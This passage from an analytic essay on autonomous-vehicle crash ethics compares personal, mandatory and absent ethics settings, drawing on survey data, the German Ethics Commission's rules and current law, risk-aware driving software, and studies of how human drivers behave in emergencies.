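| 0.4 | ¼ × 0.9 = 0.225 | ¾ × 0.4 = 0.30 |

She would want the car to stay on the road in the first case and go over the cliff in the second. A car that minimises expected deaths would do the same, because her risk is the expected number of deaths divided by four. She can prefer this rule without caring about anyone but herself.

But real people do not have equal chances. A man who goes everywhere by car might have a one in two chance of being the passenger in such an emergency. Going over the cliff would then give him a 0.45 risk of death, while staying would give him a 0.2 risk even in the second case, so he would vote to stay. Someone who never rides in cars would vote for the cliff. Behind the veil, both must ignore what they know about their own habits. That may be fair, but it means neither has really agreed to the result. The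 argument works as a bargain between self-interested people only if each person's risks on foot and in cars are fairly well balanced.

Rawls himself did not want to add up harms in this way. As Bracanović points out, he objected to imposing sacrifices on a few people so that many others could gain more. A cautious person behind the veil might prefer to limit the worst risk that anyone faces. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) describes a "Rawlsian" car that does this. In one example, if the car drives on, each of five pedestrians has an 80 per cent risk of death and the owner has a 10 per cent risk. If it swerves, each pedestrian's risk falls to 10 per cent and the owner's rises to 90 per cent. The Rawlsian car drives on because the highest risk anyone faces is then 80 per cent instead of 90, even though the expected number of deaths is 4.1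 instead of 1.4. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 68 per cent risk of death if the car drove on and a 23 per cent risk if it swerved. It is hard to see why people who did not know their position would choose the Rawlsian car.

The passenger who dies at the foot of the cliff might complain that the rule did nothing for him. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answered a similar complaint about introducing driverless cars. They argued that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision, not on what happens later. If a man has to travel from Egypt to South Africa and flying is much safer than sailing, a friend who tells him to fly gives him good advice, even if the plane crashes and a colleague who sails has a pleasant voyage. The same reasoning can justify a rule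 about crashes, as long as the rule lowers the passenger's risk.

### Approving of the rule and buying the car

People don't choose a car from behind a veil of ignorance, because they know they will be riding in it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of American residents, conducted between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed a simple attention check, typically about a tenth of each sample.

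| Survey | People | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76 per cent thought so |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing the passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23 per cent approved when it saved only one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car in which they would ride with a family member | Median likelihood 19 if it minimised deaths, 50 if it protected passengers |
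| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among several algorithms | A car that would kill its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice compulsory by law | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such a law | Median likelihood 21 with the law, 59 without |

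In the fifth survey, people thought a sacrifice was about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to let the law enforce the sacrifice for algorithms than for drivers, perhaps because an algorithm needs some rule anyway. But even when the algorithm would save ten lives, their average agreement with legal enforcement was low, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100.

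Each person, then, would like other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers but his own to protect him. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concluded that a law might be necessary to overcome this preference, but might also lead to more deaths by putting people off driverless cars. Suppose that switching to driverless cars would save a thousand lives a year in some country, and that a mandatory setting would save another ten. If the law delayed the switch by a year, it would take a century for the setting to save as many lives as the delay lost.

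They also warned that they had measured opinion at the beginning of a public debate. Their scenarios left no doubt about who would die, whereas a real buyer would weigh a tiny chance of a dilemma against a large gain in everyday safety. Robotaxi passengers do not buy the car, but they could still avoid driverless taxis if they disliked the rule.

Later studies mostly found the same moral approval. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen studies, including these surveys. In twelve of them, people generally favoured saving the greater number, at least in some conditions. The largest was the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from more than 200 countries made about 40 million choices between imaginary victims. But forced choices may exaggerate this preference. When Bigman and Gray let people choose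 to treat both groups equally, about 40 per cent did so.

People's answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves as the passenger or the pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most of those who took the passenger's perspective favoured sacrificing the passenger. This gives some support to the contractarian, who needs people to consider more than their own interests.

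The gap between approving of a car's rule and buying the car has proved more complicated. Sui asked 460 people in China whether they would design cars with four different rules and whether they would buy them. A "hybrid" car would not sacrifice its passenger, but would save the larger group when only pedestrians were at risk.

| Rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 56% | 44% |
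| Minimise the worst risk ("Rawlsian") | 58% | 56% |
| Protect the owner | 39% | 42% |
| Hybrid | 84% | 77% |

So people were no keener to buy a car that always protected its owner than one that might sacrifice its owner. But about twice as many people wanted the hybrid car as the egoistic one, even though the two do the same thing whenever the owner's life is at stake. Sui always presented the hybrid last and described the egoistic car as directly sacrificing pedestrians, so the order and wording may explain part of the difference. People may also care about what the car does when its owner is safe.

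Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, asking them to imagine driverless cars that cost the same as ordinary ones but were much safer. Most British participants wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while the Japanese preferred one that would save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy if the law fixed the setting than if they could choose it. The researchers concluded that offering a choice might save more lives overall. Their samples were not representative, and the purchases were hypothetical. Even if they are right about sales, they have not explained why buyers should decide how much a pedestrian's life counts.

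### What the German Commission allowed and forbade

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, considering a rule for every car, put human life before animals and property and banned any choice between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Older people are more likely to die in a crash, so a car that ignores age will estimate deaths less accurately and may sometimes cause more of them. Most people would probably accept this so that cars don't give their lives less weight as they grow older.

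The Commission also forbade cars to "offset" victims against one another, meaning to sacrifice some people in order to save a greater number. This is hard to reconcile with its view that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.

The Commission began with a 2006 judgment on Germany's Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked aircraft with passengers on board. The Federal Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others would reduce them to mere instruments. The Commission thought programming a car was different, because nobody knows at that stage who the victims will be. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify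 beforehand but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, even in an emergency. As with a death caused by a faulty airbag, the manufacturer would not be liable if it had done everything reasonable to reduce the risk. But the Commission added that if several people were already in immediate danger, it might be reasonable to choose the option that killed the fewest people. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

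However, a car follows its programming in particular emergencies. If engineers program it to minimise deaths, it will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid five. The engineers did not know who that person would be when they wrote the rule, but the car still sacrifices him to save the others.

The Commission's ban on sacrificing people who have no part in creating the risk suggests a way to reconcile its positions. Suppose a car's brakes fail in front of four people crossing the road, three on the left and one on the right, and the car cannot avoid them all. It will hit someone anyway, so steering right only limits the harm. But if the fourth person is standing on the pavement, steering towards him endangers someone who was safe. Engineers could therefore program cars to reduce deaths among people already in their path without endangering anyone else.

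This distinction does not settle every case, because the Commission did not define who was uninvolved. A pedestrian on a crossing, for example, takes part in traffic but creates hardly any of its danger. The comparison with vaccination is also imperfect, since a vaccine harms people by accident, whereas the car steers towards one person because he is alone. Nor would the rule reduce everyone's risk equally. Saving the larger group helps children who walk to school together more than a man who always walks alone, and might even leave him worse off. A more realistic requirement would be that the rule put nobody at greater risk than before.

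### The survival lottery

Bracanović thinks that even people who judge rules by their results should reject a mandatory setting. He compares it to the survival lottery, imagined by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone has a number, and when two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random. Doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the patients. The lottery would save lives on balance, and nobody would know in advance whom it would kill, but people would live in fear of being picked. Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting for cars would cause similar fear, especially since people are in traffic nearly every day.

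People already face random death in traffic without much distress, and a rule that lowered the risk might reassure them. Bracanović replies that the lottery could be defended in the same way and would still terrify people. He does not claim to have shown how people would feel about such cars.

In the survival lottery, the healthy man is in no danger until the computer picks him. A car that mounts the pavement to kill one person instead of three treats that person in much the same way, and people might well fear it. A car that cannot stop and steers towards the fewest people in front of it is different, because those people were already in danger. The lottery is therefore a good argument against letting cars endanger bystanders, but a much weaker one against mandatory settings in general.

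### What the law requires now

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, adopted only some of the Commission's rules. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harming one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act contains no general ban on offsetting lives and no duty to save the greater number.

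A representative of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. A German decree of June 2022 ruled this out by requiring that a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering others must not give those others less protection than its occupants. The European Union adopted much the same rule for fully automated vehicles that August, and also banned weighting people by personal characteristics. A knob with an egoistic mode would therefore be illegal in such a car, and the hybrid rule that most of Sui's participants wanted apparently would be too.

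In the hillside case, these laws stop engineers from counting the passenger's life double but still leave them much to decide. They could program the car to minimise expected deaths. The Act does not forbid this, although most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity does. They could also program it to brake and never leave the road. This protects the passenger and endangers the children, but it would equally protect a walker at the foot of the slope, so the engineers could argue that it does not favour occupants. If both designs are lawful, one car could go over the cliff where another would stay on the road, so Germany would not yet have one rule for everyone.

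An expert group that advised the European Commission doubted that the law could settle every outcome. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the group treated a dilemma as an extreme case of the risks that a car manages all the time, and noted that engineers may find it hard to say when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. It therefore proposed accepting what a car does in a dilemma if the car followed the right principles throughout the events leading up to the crash and nothing reasonable could have prevented the situation.

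Those principles concern how risk is shared among road users in everyday driving. If cyclists suffer more than their share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars might have to slow down near them or leave them more room. No group of road users should be in more danger than it would be with conventional cars. This condition would protect the child who always walks and is left out of a bargain among car owners. It would also give voters something more useful to decide than whom a car should kill, since such dilemmas are far rarer than ordinary encounters with cars. But engineers would still need a rule for what the car should do if it has slowed for the bend and still cannot stop.

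Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself contains no rule on whom a car should spare.

### Obeying a rule one helped to make

Suppose a parliament filled this gap and required every car to minimise expected deaths. A passenger whose car went over the cliff would die because of a rule he had been able to vote on. A critic of delegation would still call him heteronomous, since others had decided for him. A democrat can answer that the passenger was governing himself together with his fellow citizens. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people are free when they obey a law they have given themselves, and Kant's idea of autonomy is similar.

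Bracanović considers the reply that the objection from autonomy may lose force if citizens vote to give up some of their autonomy in return for a lower risk of dying in traffic. He answers that a majority is not necessarily right. A referendum on abortion, euthanasia or capital punishment does not settle whether these practices are wrong, especially if the vote is close. He thinks the same applies to a vote on cars in a society whose members have very different values.

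Bracanović is right that voting cannot make a rule morally correct. But the argument from disempowerment is about who has the right to decide, and a driver may have the right to decide about his own sacrifice even if he decides badly. If so, a parliament can also have authority over cars without being infallible. Bracanović's answer shows that people may keep criticising the rule after the vote, but not that they were wrong to vote on it.

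The people who lose the vote are a greater difficulty for the democrat. If 51 per cent choose the cliff, the other 49 per cent must ride under a rule they rejected. Democracies accept this for speed limits, which also affect who dies, because the losers had an equal vote and can try to change the law. Yet nobody is singled out to die under a speed limit, as the passenger is under the cliff rule. Whether the comparison is fair depends on when one judges the rule. The contractarian judges it before the journey, when it exposes the passenger to a minute risk of a kind that majorities impose on people all the time. The critic judges it in the last two seconds, when it means almost certain death.

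The critic has a good reason not to look only at the beginning, because constitutions give people rights against the majority that still hold in an emergency. The German Commission wanted parliaments to weigh safety against freedom within the limits of fundamental rights, rather than always put safety first. It also would not impose a duty on anyone to die for others.

Bracanović also imagines an ethics committee that can freeze time just before a crash and calmly consider whom the car should hit. He believes the committee would still be using its victims merely as means, because it would not consult them. His objection therefore applies to people as well as machines. It also suggests that consulting people matters. A vote does consult them, but only in advance and in general terms, and it leaves out the children on the road, who are too young to vote.

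People may want to control their own sacrifice even if they agree with the rule. In *Willingness to take responsibility* (2024), participants in video and text surveys learned which path their automated car would take and could choose to drive themselves. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver to save pedestrians, 88.2 per cent took over. Even among those whose own intentions matched the car's, 77.4 per cent did. They may have wanted the sacrifice to be their own act, as critics of delegation would expect, or they may equally have wanted the chance to change their minds. None of them had voted on what the car would do, so the result does not show whether a vote would have led them to accept it. But it suggests that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their drivers would be hard to enforce if drivers could take over.

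A parliament could avoid much of this conflict by requiring cars only to brake and stay on the road, and letting passengers volunteer for any greater risk. Some conflict would remain, because parents who wanted every car to go over the cliff would have been outvoted.

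## Writing no rule for choosing between lives

A law that only required cars to brake and stay on the road would contain no rule for preferring one human life to another, and some people think engineers should not add one. A car with no ethics setting tries to avoid emergencies and brakes if one happens anyway, without comparing the people it might hit.

### Bracanović's three options

Bracanović sees a choice between personal settings, a mandatory setting and no setting. He argues for the third by eliminating the others.

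| Setting | Kantian objection | Utilitarian objection | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Selfish owners use other people merely as means | It is partial and costs lives | Most |
| Mandatory | The state overrides individuals and uses victims merely as means | It makes people afraid | Fewest |
| None | Nothing comparable | It saves fewer lives than a mandatory setting | In between |

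Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. In the hillside case, suppose each of the three children has a 0.4 risk of death if the car brakes and stays on the road. Over a hundred such cases, 120 children would die on average, compared with 90 passengers if the cars went over the cliff. Bracanović would accept the 30 extra deaths because he thinks it matters how lives are saved. He points out that most people reject torturing kidnappers, even though it might sometimes save someone.

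That reply suits a Kantian better than a utilitarian, who can reject a life-saving practice only if it does more harm than good. To persuade the utilitarian, Bracanović relies on his comparison with the survival lottery. If doctors killed healthy people for their organs, patients might avoid hospitals, and more people could die in the long run. He gives no evidence that a mandatory setting would have a similar effect. He could have made a stronger case from car sales. A mandatory setting might put off some buyers, who would probably object less to a car that simply brakes.

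To rule out personal settings, he also relies on the assumption that owners would mostly choose selfishly. His objection to selfishness would not apply if owners could only choose to accept more risk for the sake of others.

### Rule 8 of the German report

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving explained its doubts about programming choices between lives in the eighth of its twenty rules. It said that engineers should design cars to avoid accidents, but that they cannot standardise decisions in genuine dilemmas or write software that replaces the judgement of a responsible driver. Rules written in advance cannot anticipate every detail such a driver might notice. On the hillside, for example, the driver might see that the oldest child has noticed the car and is pulling the others towards the verge.

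The Commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated cars and learn from them.

But a driverless car has no responsible driver. If engineers leave the rule out, the car still has to do something, and nobody on board makes the decision. Rule 8 is therefore a better argument for keeping a person in charge than for building a driverless car without such a rule.

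### Slowing down and braking

The Commission put more weight on preventing dilemmas. It wanted manufacturers to use every available means, such as keeping cars to roads they can handle, improving their brakes, and warning people at risk. Engineers can also make cars slow down before a blind bend.

A car's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the rate at which they slow it. Suppose the bend on the hillside lets the car see 30 metres ahead, its brakes act after half a second, and they then take 7 metres per second off its speed every second. At 50 km/h, it stops in about 21 metres, well short of any children it can see. At 70 km/h, it needs 37 metres and is still travelling at about 35 km/h when it reaches them. In this version of the hillside case, the dilemma arises only because the car took the bend too fast.

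Some robots already plan in this way. Goodall describes a method that checks each possible path to make sure it never makes a collision inevitable. He adds that even perfect sensors cannot guarantee this among unpredictable people and animals. For example, a child may still run out from behind a rock five metres ahead.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it swerves or not, with no other vehicles involved. She argues that it should brake as hard as it can in a straight line. The car is too close to the obstacle ahead to stop in time, so only a sharp swerve could miss it, and at speed that may make the car lose control and hit anyone nearby. To know that the swerve was worth the risk, the car would need far more information than its sensors are likely to provide. Davnall quotes Andrew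 Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

Her argument does not cover motorways, where other vehicles are usually close by and Goodall thought combining braking with swerving was often more effective. It also fits the hillside case poorly, because going over the cliff spares the children, whereas a car that swerves in a street may slide into bystanders.

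Braking doesn't treat everyone alike either. On the hillside, a car that brakes and goes straight on puts the children at risk and protects its passenger, just as a selfish setting would. In other cases, it does the opposite. Davnall discusses an example by Fiona Woollard in which a tree falls in front of a car with five passengers. A pedestrian is walking on one pavement, and a crowd of schoolchildren is waiting on the other. If the car brakes without swerving, only its passengers are in danger. Braking favours whoever is not in front of the car. It is fairer than always favouring the passenger and keeps bystanders out of the crash, but it still determines who bears the danger.

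### Passing a cyclist

A car's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and its position in the lane distribute danger between people long before it has to make an emergency stop. Software that plans a car's path often compares the options by expected risk, as in Goodall's formula. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that design choices in this mathematics matter far more morally than the trolley problem, which has drawn attention away from them.

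Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist has 2.5 metres of free space to divide between the cyclist and an oncoming lorry. If the car hits the cyclist, he has a one in ten chance of dying. If it hits the lorry, the car's only passenger has a one in five chance of dying, and the lorry driver is unhurt. The table gives invented figures for a million such passes, which are much more dangerous than real ones.

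| Room beside cyclist | Room beside lorry | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 40 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 16 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.25 m | 1.25 m | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 m | 0.8 m | 2 | 40 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

None of these cars needs a rule about whose life matters more, but engineers who wanted to protect their customer would choose the first row, and those who wanted to protect the cyclist would choose the last. The second row has the fewest deaths and the third has the fewest collisions. Even "avoid collisions" distributes danger unequally, since it makes the passenger twice as likely to die as the cyclist.

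A defender of having no setting can say that the car should wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, and in this example that is clearly right. If each wait lasted ten seconds, a million of them would take up nearly four months of passengers' time and save about three lives. But a car that never put cyclists at any risk could never overtake one. The engineers have to accept a small risk to the cyclist at some speed and distance so that the passenger can get where he is going.

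### One method, step by step

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car to take everybody's risk into account. During training, the software works out the cost of a planned path as follows:

1. It predicts where each nearby road user will be at each moment over the next two seconds or less, and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. It checks whether the car would overlap with anyone's predicted position. If so, the probability of a collision is P = e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the car and that position, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. P is 0.61 when D is 1, and 0.14 when D is 2.
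3. It estimates the harm H to each party, from 0 to 1, based on their speeds and masses. If an 1,800-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with his bicycle, 95 per cent of the difference in speed counts towards the cyclist's harm and 5 per cent towards the car's.
4. It multiplies probability by harm to get each party's risk, R = P × H, and keeps the highest value along the path.
5. It combines the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Each of the three has a weight, and the weighted sum is the path's cost.

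Training rewards the car for making progress and increases a penalty when the total cost exceeds a set limit. The trained network then chooses a speed and position directly. Its code contains no rule about whom to spare, although the weights in step 5 have shaped how it drives.

Li and Okhrin trained their cars on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others. The average risk score for other road users was 0.398 for a car trained without any of these risk measures, 0.099 for one trained only on its own risk, and 0.071 for one trained on everyone's risk with the strictest limit. The last two scores varied too much to say confidently which car was safer, but both cars were much safer for others than the first. In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car trained without the risk measures tried to squeeze past, while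 the one trained on everyone's risk stayed behind.

The method is less thorough than it looks. Step 2 assigns no risk to a close pass if the predicted positions do not overlap, so the formula might not distinguish a gap of 0.8 metres from one of 1.7. The aims in step 5 can also conflict. If one path gives two people risks of 1 and 3 in a million and another gives each of them a risk of 3 in a million, the first has the lower average risk, but the second spreads risk more equally. The simulation also gave the software accurate information about its surroundings, which a real car would lack.

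When Li and Okhrin trained a car without the ethical costs, they still had to penalize it for crashing. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. On the hillside, these penalties would make going over the cliff as bad as hitting a child. Li and Okhrin presumably didn't choose them with such a case in mind, but the car would have learned from them.

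*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of counting risk in 683 simulated scenarios. An "egoistic" car considered only its own risk, an "altruistic" car only the risk to others, and a "collective" car the average of the two. The risk to others included how hard the car was for them to predict, as when it approaches from someone's blind spot. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic car had the highest total risk, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently protecting others better. These figures are risk scores rather than injuries, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. The three cars distributed risk differently without any special rule for emergencies.

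### Whether sharing risk is choosing between lives

Bracanović could reply that exposing a cyclist to a tiny risk is different from picking him out to die. The car that leaves him 1.1 metres of space has not selected a victim, and nearly always nobody is hurt. This difference is real, as it is with speed limits, and it supports a ban on selecting victims. But the rest of the software is still not morally neutral, because engineers may know roughly how many cyclists and passengers will die over millions of journeys.

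Bracanović himself quotes an example of this from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Two companies each sell cars that prevent 80 per cent of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, while with the other's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. If there were once a thousand deaths, the first company's cars would now kill 100 pedestrians and the second's would kill 180. Lane position and speed could be enough to produce this difference, without an ethics setting in either company's cars.

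It is also hard to stop a car from weighing risks in an emergency. CNPEN's *Ethical Issues Regarding “Autonomous Vehicles”* (2021), an opinion by France's national committee on digital ethics, lists several ways to deal with dilemmas, without recommending any. One is to write software that does not treat a dilemma as a separate kind of situation. But then the ordinary planner keeps running in the hillside case, and if it minimises expected deaths, it may drive the car over the cliff. To prevent this, engineers have to specify when the car should stop comparing risks and simply brake, which means that even a car with "no ethics setting" needs a rule for emergencies.

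Another CNPEN option is to have the car choose at random, so that people stop thinking of it as a moral agent. But an engineer who programs a coin toss has still decided to give the passenger an even chance of going over the cliff.

### What the driver still loses

A car that always brakes and stays on the road never sacrifices its passenger for the children. This answers the most dramatic part of the argument from disempowerment, because no engineer or legislator has decided that he should die for someone else. But a passenger who would have steered over the edge to save the children has to sit in a car that may kill them because its engineers decided it should brake. By the Commission's reasoning, this is still an external decision about life and death. An option to volunteer would let him make some of that decision himself, but it would be a personal ethics setting.

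He also loses smaller decisions that he would have made far more often. Drivers regularly choose how much time or safety to give up for cyclists, and a considerate driver may wait behind one for half a mile. CNPEN thought that passengers should not be entirely free to choose a driving style, because it affects safety and traffic, and wanted cars to offer only certified modes. That is a good reason to refuse a passenger who wants his car to pass closer to cyclists, but a much weaker reason to refuse one who wants to leave them more room than the law requires, provided the car does not move towards oncoming traffic. A certified mode could let him leave that extra room on every journey, whereas he will probably never face the choice on the hillside.

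## What people do in the seconds before a crash

The argument from disempowerment assumes that the driver on the hillside would have made the decision himself without the software. If he never sees the children, or flinches before he can think, the machine takes no decision away from him by steering. How much power people lose by delegating therefore depends partly on what they do in emergencies, and on whether those who risk their lives for others do so by choice.

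### Braking, steering and doing nothing

Many drivers notice the danger too late to do much about it. *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008) describes a survey, ordered by Congress, in which American investigators examined 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to Motor Authority's *NHTSA report reveals excessive speed responsible for only 5% of crashes*, 41 per cent of drivers' critical errors were failures to recognise something because of inattention or distraction. Some of these drivers may have looked up in time to act, but they had already lost most of the time they had to choose what to do. The survey has little data on pedestrians. It covered only crashes that left a car in need of towing, and its file on people outside vehicles has just 27 entries.

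*Crashing Left vs. Right* uses recordings from cameras inside cars, taken during a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving. In 96 crashes on the left side of the car, a third of the drivers braked until they skidded, 26 per cent braked and steered right, and 26 per cent did not react at all. Those who steered right were turning away from the danger, which is consistent with either a reflex or a decision. About a fifth of these crashes were collisions with animals, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people respond to a child.

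Drivers who are already running off the road behave differently. In *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, Riexinger and Gabler (2018) found from crash-recorder data that steering was the most common response, followed by braking. The drivers who braked slowed at 0.41 g on average, losing about 4 metres per second of speed every second. The car that could stop in time on the hillside, from 50 km/h, lost 7. A driver who began braking as quickly as that car, but only at 0.41 g, would hit the children at about 10 km/h. If he took a full second to start braking, he would hit them at nearly 30 km/h. The comparison is rough, because some of the drivers in the study may have been braking on grass or gravel. Still, in an emergency that looks like a moral dilemma, it may sometimes be that the driver should simply have braked earlier and harder.

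Drivers often have very little time to do even that. Riexinger and Gabler estimated that between 23 and 71 per cent of the crashes happened before the driver could have reacted to a lane-departure warning, a wide range, presumably because reaction times vary so much. *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data* gives a median of 1.35 to 1.44 seconds between the event that set off a crash at a junction and the collision. In that time a driver has to notice the other vehicle, understand what it is doing, and move his foot or hands before the car begins to respond.

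Drivers seem to do little weighing of options in the seconds before a crash. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* summarises earlier studies in which drivers tended to brake even where steering might have worked better. When they did steer, they tended to swerve in the direction the obstacle was moving. If a child is running across the road from left to right, for example, a driver who swerves right moves the same way she does, when he might have passed behind her by swerving left. Two of the studies also suggested that drivers are less likely to swerve when they have between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds than when they have less time or more. People may swerve by reflex when they have almost no time and on purpose when they have a little more, but the studies do not establish this.

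Better recorders will not show what a driver saw or intended. Most can store only the last five seconds before a crash (Chen, Tatem and Gabler, *Event Data Recorder Duration Study*, 2022). The American road safety agency, NHTSA, has since extended the required period to 20 seconds and raised the number of readings from two a second to ten (*Event Data Recorders*, 2024). In an emergency lasting 1.4 seconds, an old recorder would take about three readings and a new one about fourteen. Either might show that a driver turned the wheel towards a cliff, but could not show whether he did it to save the children or had even seen the cliff.

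### One second or four

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University tried to observe such choices directly by putting 105 people aged 18 to 60 in a virtual car. Each participant wore a headset and sat at the wheel on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals and people. Participants could not brake or sacrifice themselves to save others. They had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another.

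In some trials one lane was empty, so the right answer was obvious. Participants still hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds, and in 12 per cent when they had one. Someone pressing keys at random would be wrong half the time, so people would have an error rate of about 12 per cent if they guessed in about a quarter of the trials and chose correctly in the rest.

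The researchers also asked whether a simple scale could predict the choices between two obstacles. They gave each obstacle a single value. Leaving aside which lane the car started in, the probability that a participant spares obstacle A, with value a, and hits obstacle B, with value b, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

In the four-second trials, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5 per cent chance of being spared instead of the man. This model correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of choices when people had four seconds, but 80.8 per cent when they had one. The values also moved closer together under time pressure. People seem to have had fairly consistent preferences that they could not always act on in a second, although Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether the preferences had also become less clear.

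They concluded that an algorithm can be much better than a person at making such decisions under high time pressure. The experiment may overstate how well human drivers decide, since the participants, unlike real drivers, knew that a dilemma was coming. But real drivers have years of practice with a steering wheel and pedals, while the participants had only just learned to change lanes with arrow keys.

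### Driving off a virtual cliff

A second Osnabrück experiment made people choose whether to sacrifice themselves to save others, the choice that matters most to critics of delegation. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested 216 people. It excluded 15 who stopped early because they felt sick or objected to the experiment, and 12 who did badly in training, which left 189 with an average age of 24. In the cliff trials, participants drove along a mountain road at a constant 36 km/h. A group of men stood in one lane, and the other lane ended in a chasm behind a warning sign. Participants had four seconds to choose a lane.

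*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same 189 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It reported how many participants drove into the chasm for each size of group.

| Men in the road | Participants who drove off the cliff |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | About 70% |

Faulhaber and colleagues wrote that about half the participants were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves to save "only one avatar", a single computer-generated figure. But they also describe every group in the cliff trials as having between two and seven men, so no participant could choose to die for just one. The claim probably rests on the 52 per cent who drove off the cliff to save two.

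Bergmann and colleagues also found that participants differed in their choices. In their study, 39 per cent sacrificed themselves every time and 20 per cent never did. Another 17 per cent saved themselves when the group was small and sacrificed themselves once it reached a certain size. The remaining 24 per cent followed none of these patterns exactly. These differences are better evidence for the critic of delegation than the overall percentage, because they suggest that people with four seconds to decide can act on a view about their own sacrifice. They also suggest that these views differ, so any single rule for every car would overrule many people.

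The German Ethics Commission had refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves. Bergmann told FitzGeorge-Balfour, in *Should ethics or human intuition drive the moral judgments of driverless cars?*, that people would not be happy with cars that followed its guidelines, but the experiment does not support that conclusion. Someone who would drive himself off a cliff to save two strangers may still not want his car to do it for him, and the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggest that many people would refuse to buy a car that would.

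### What a simulated death can show

The participants knew they would take off the headset and go home. Bergmann and colleagues accept that a simulation may not provoke the responses people have when they are really about to die. They suggest this could be an advantage, because it leaves room for moral responses instead of instinctive ones. It is an advantage for learning what people think is right, but a serious drawback for predicting how many would go over a real cliff, because fear might stop them.

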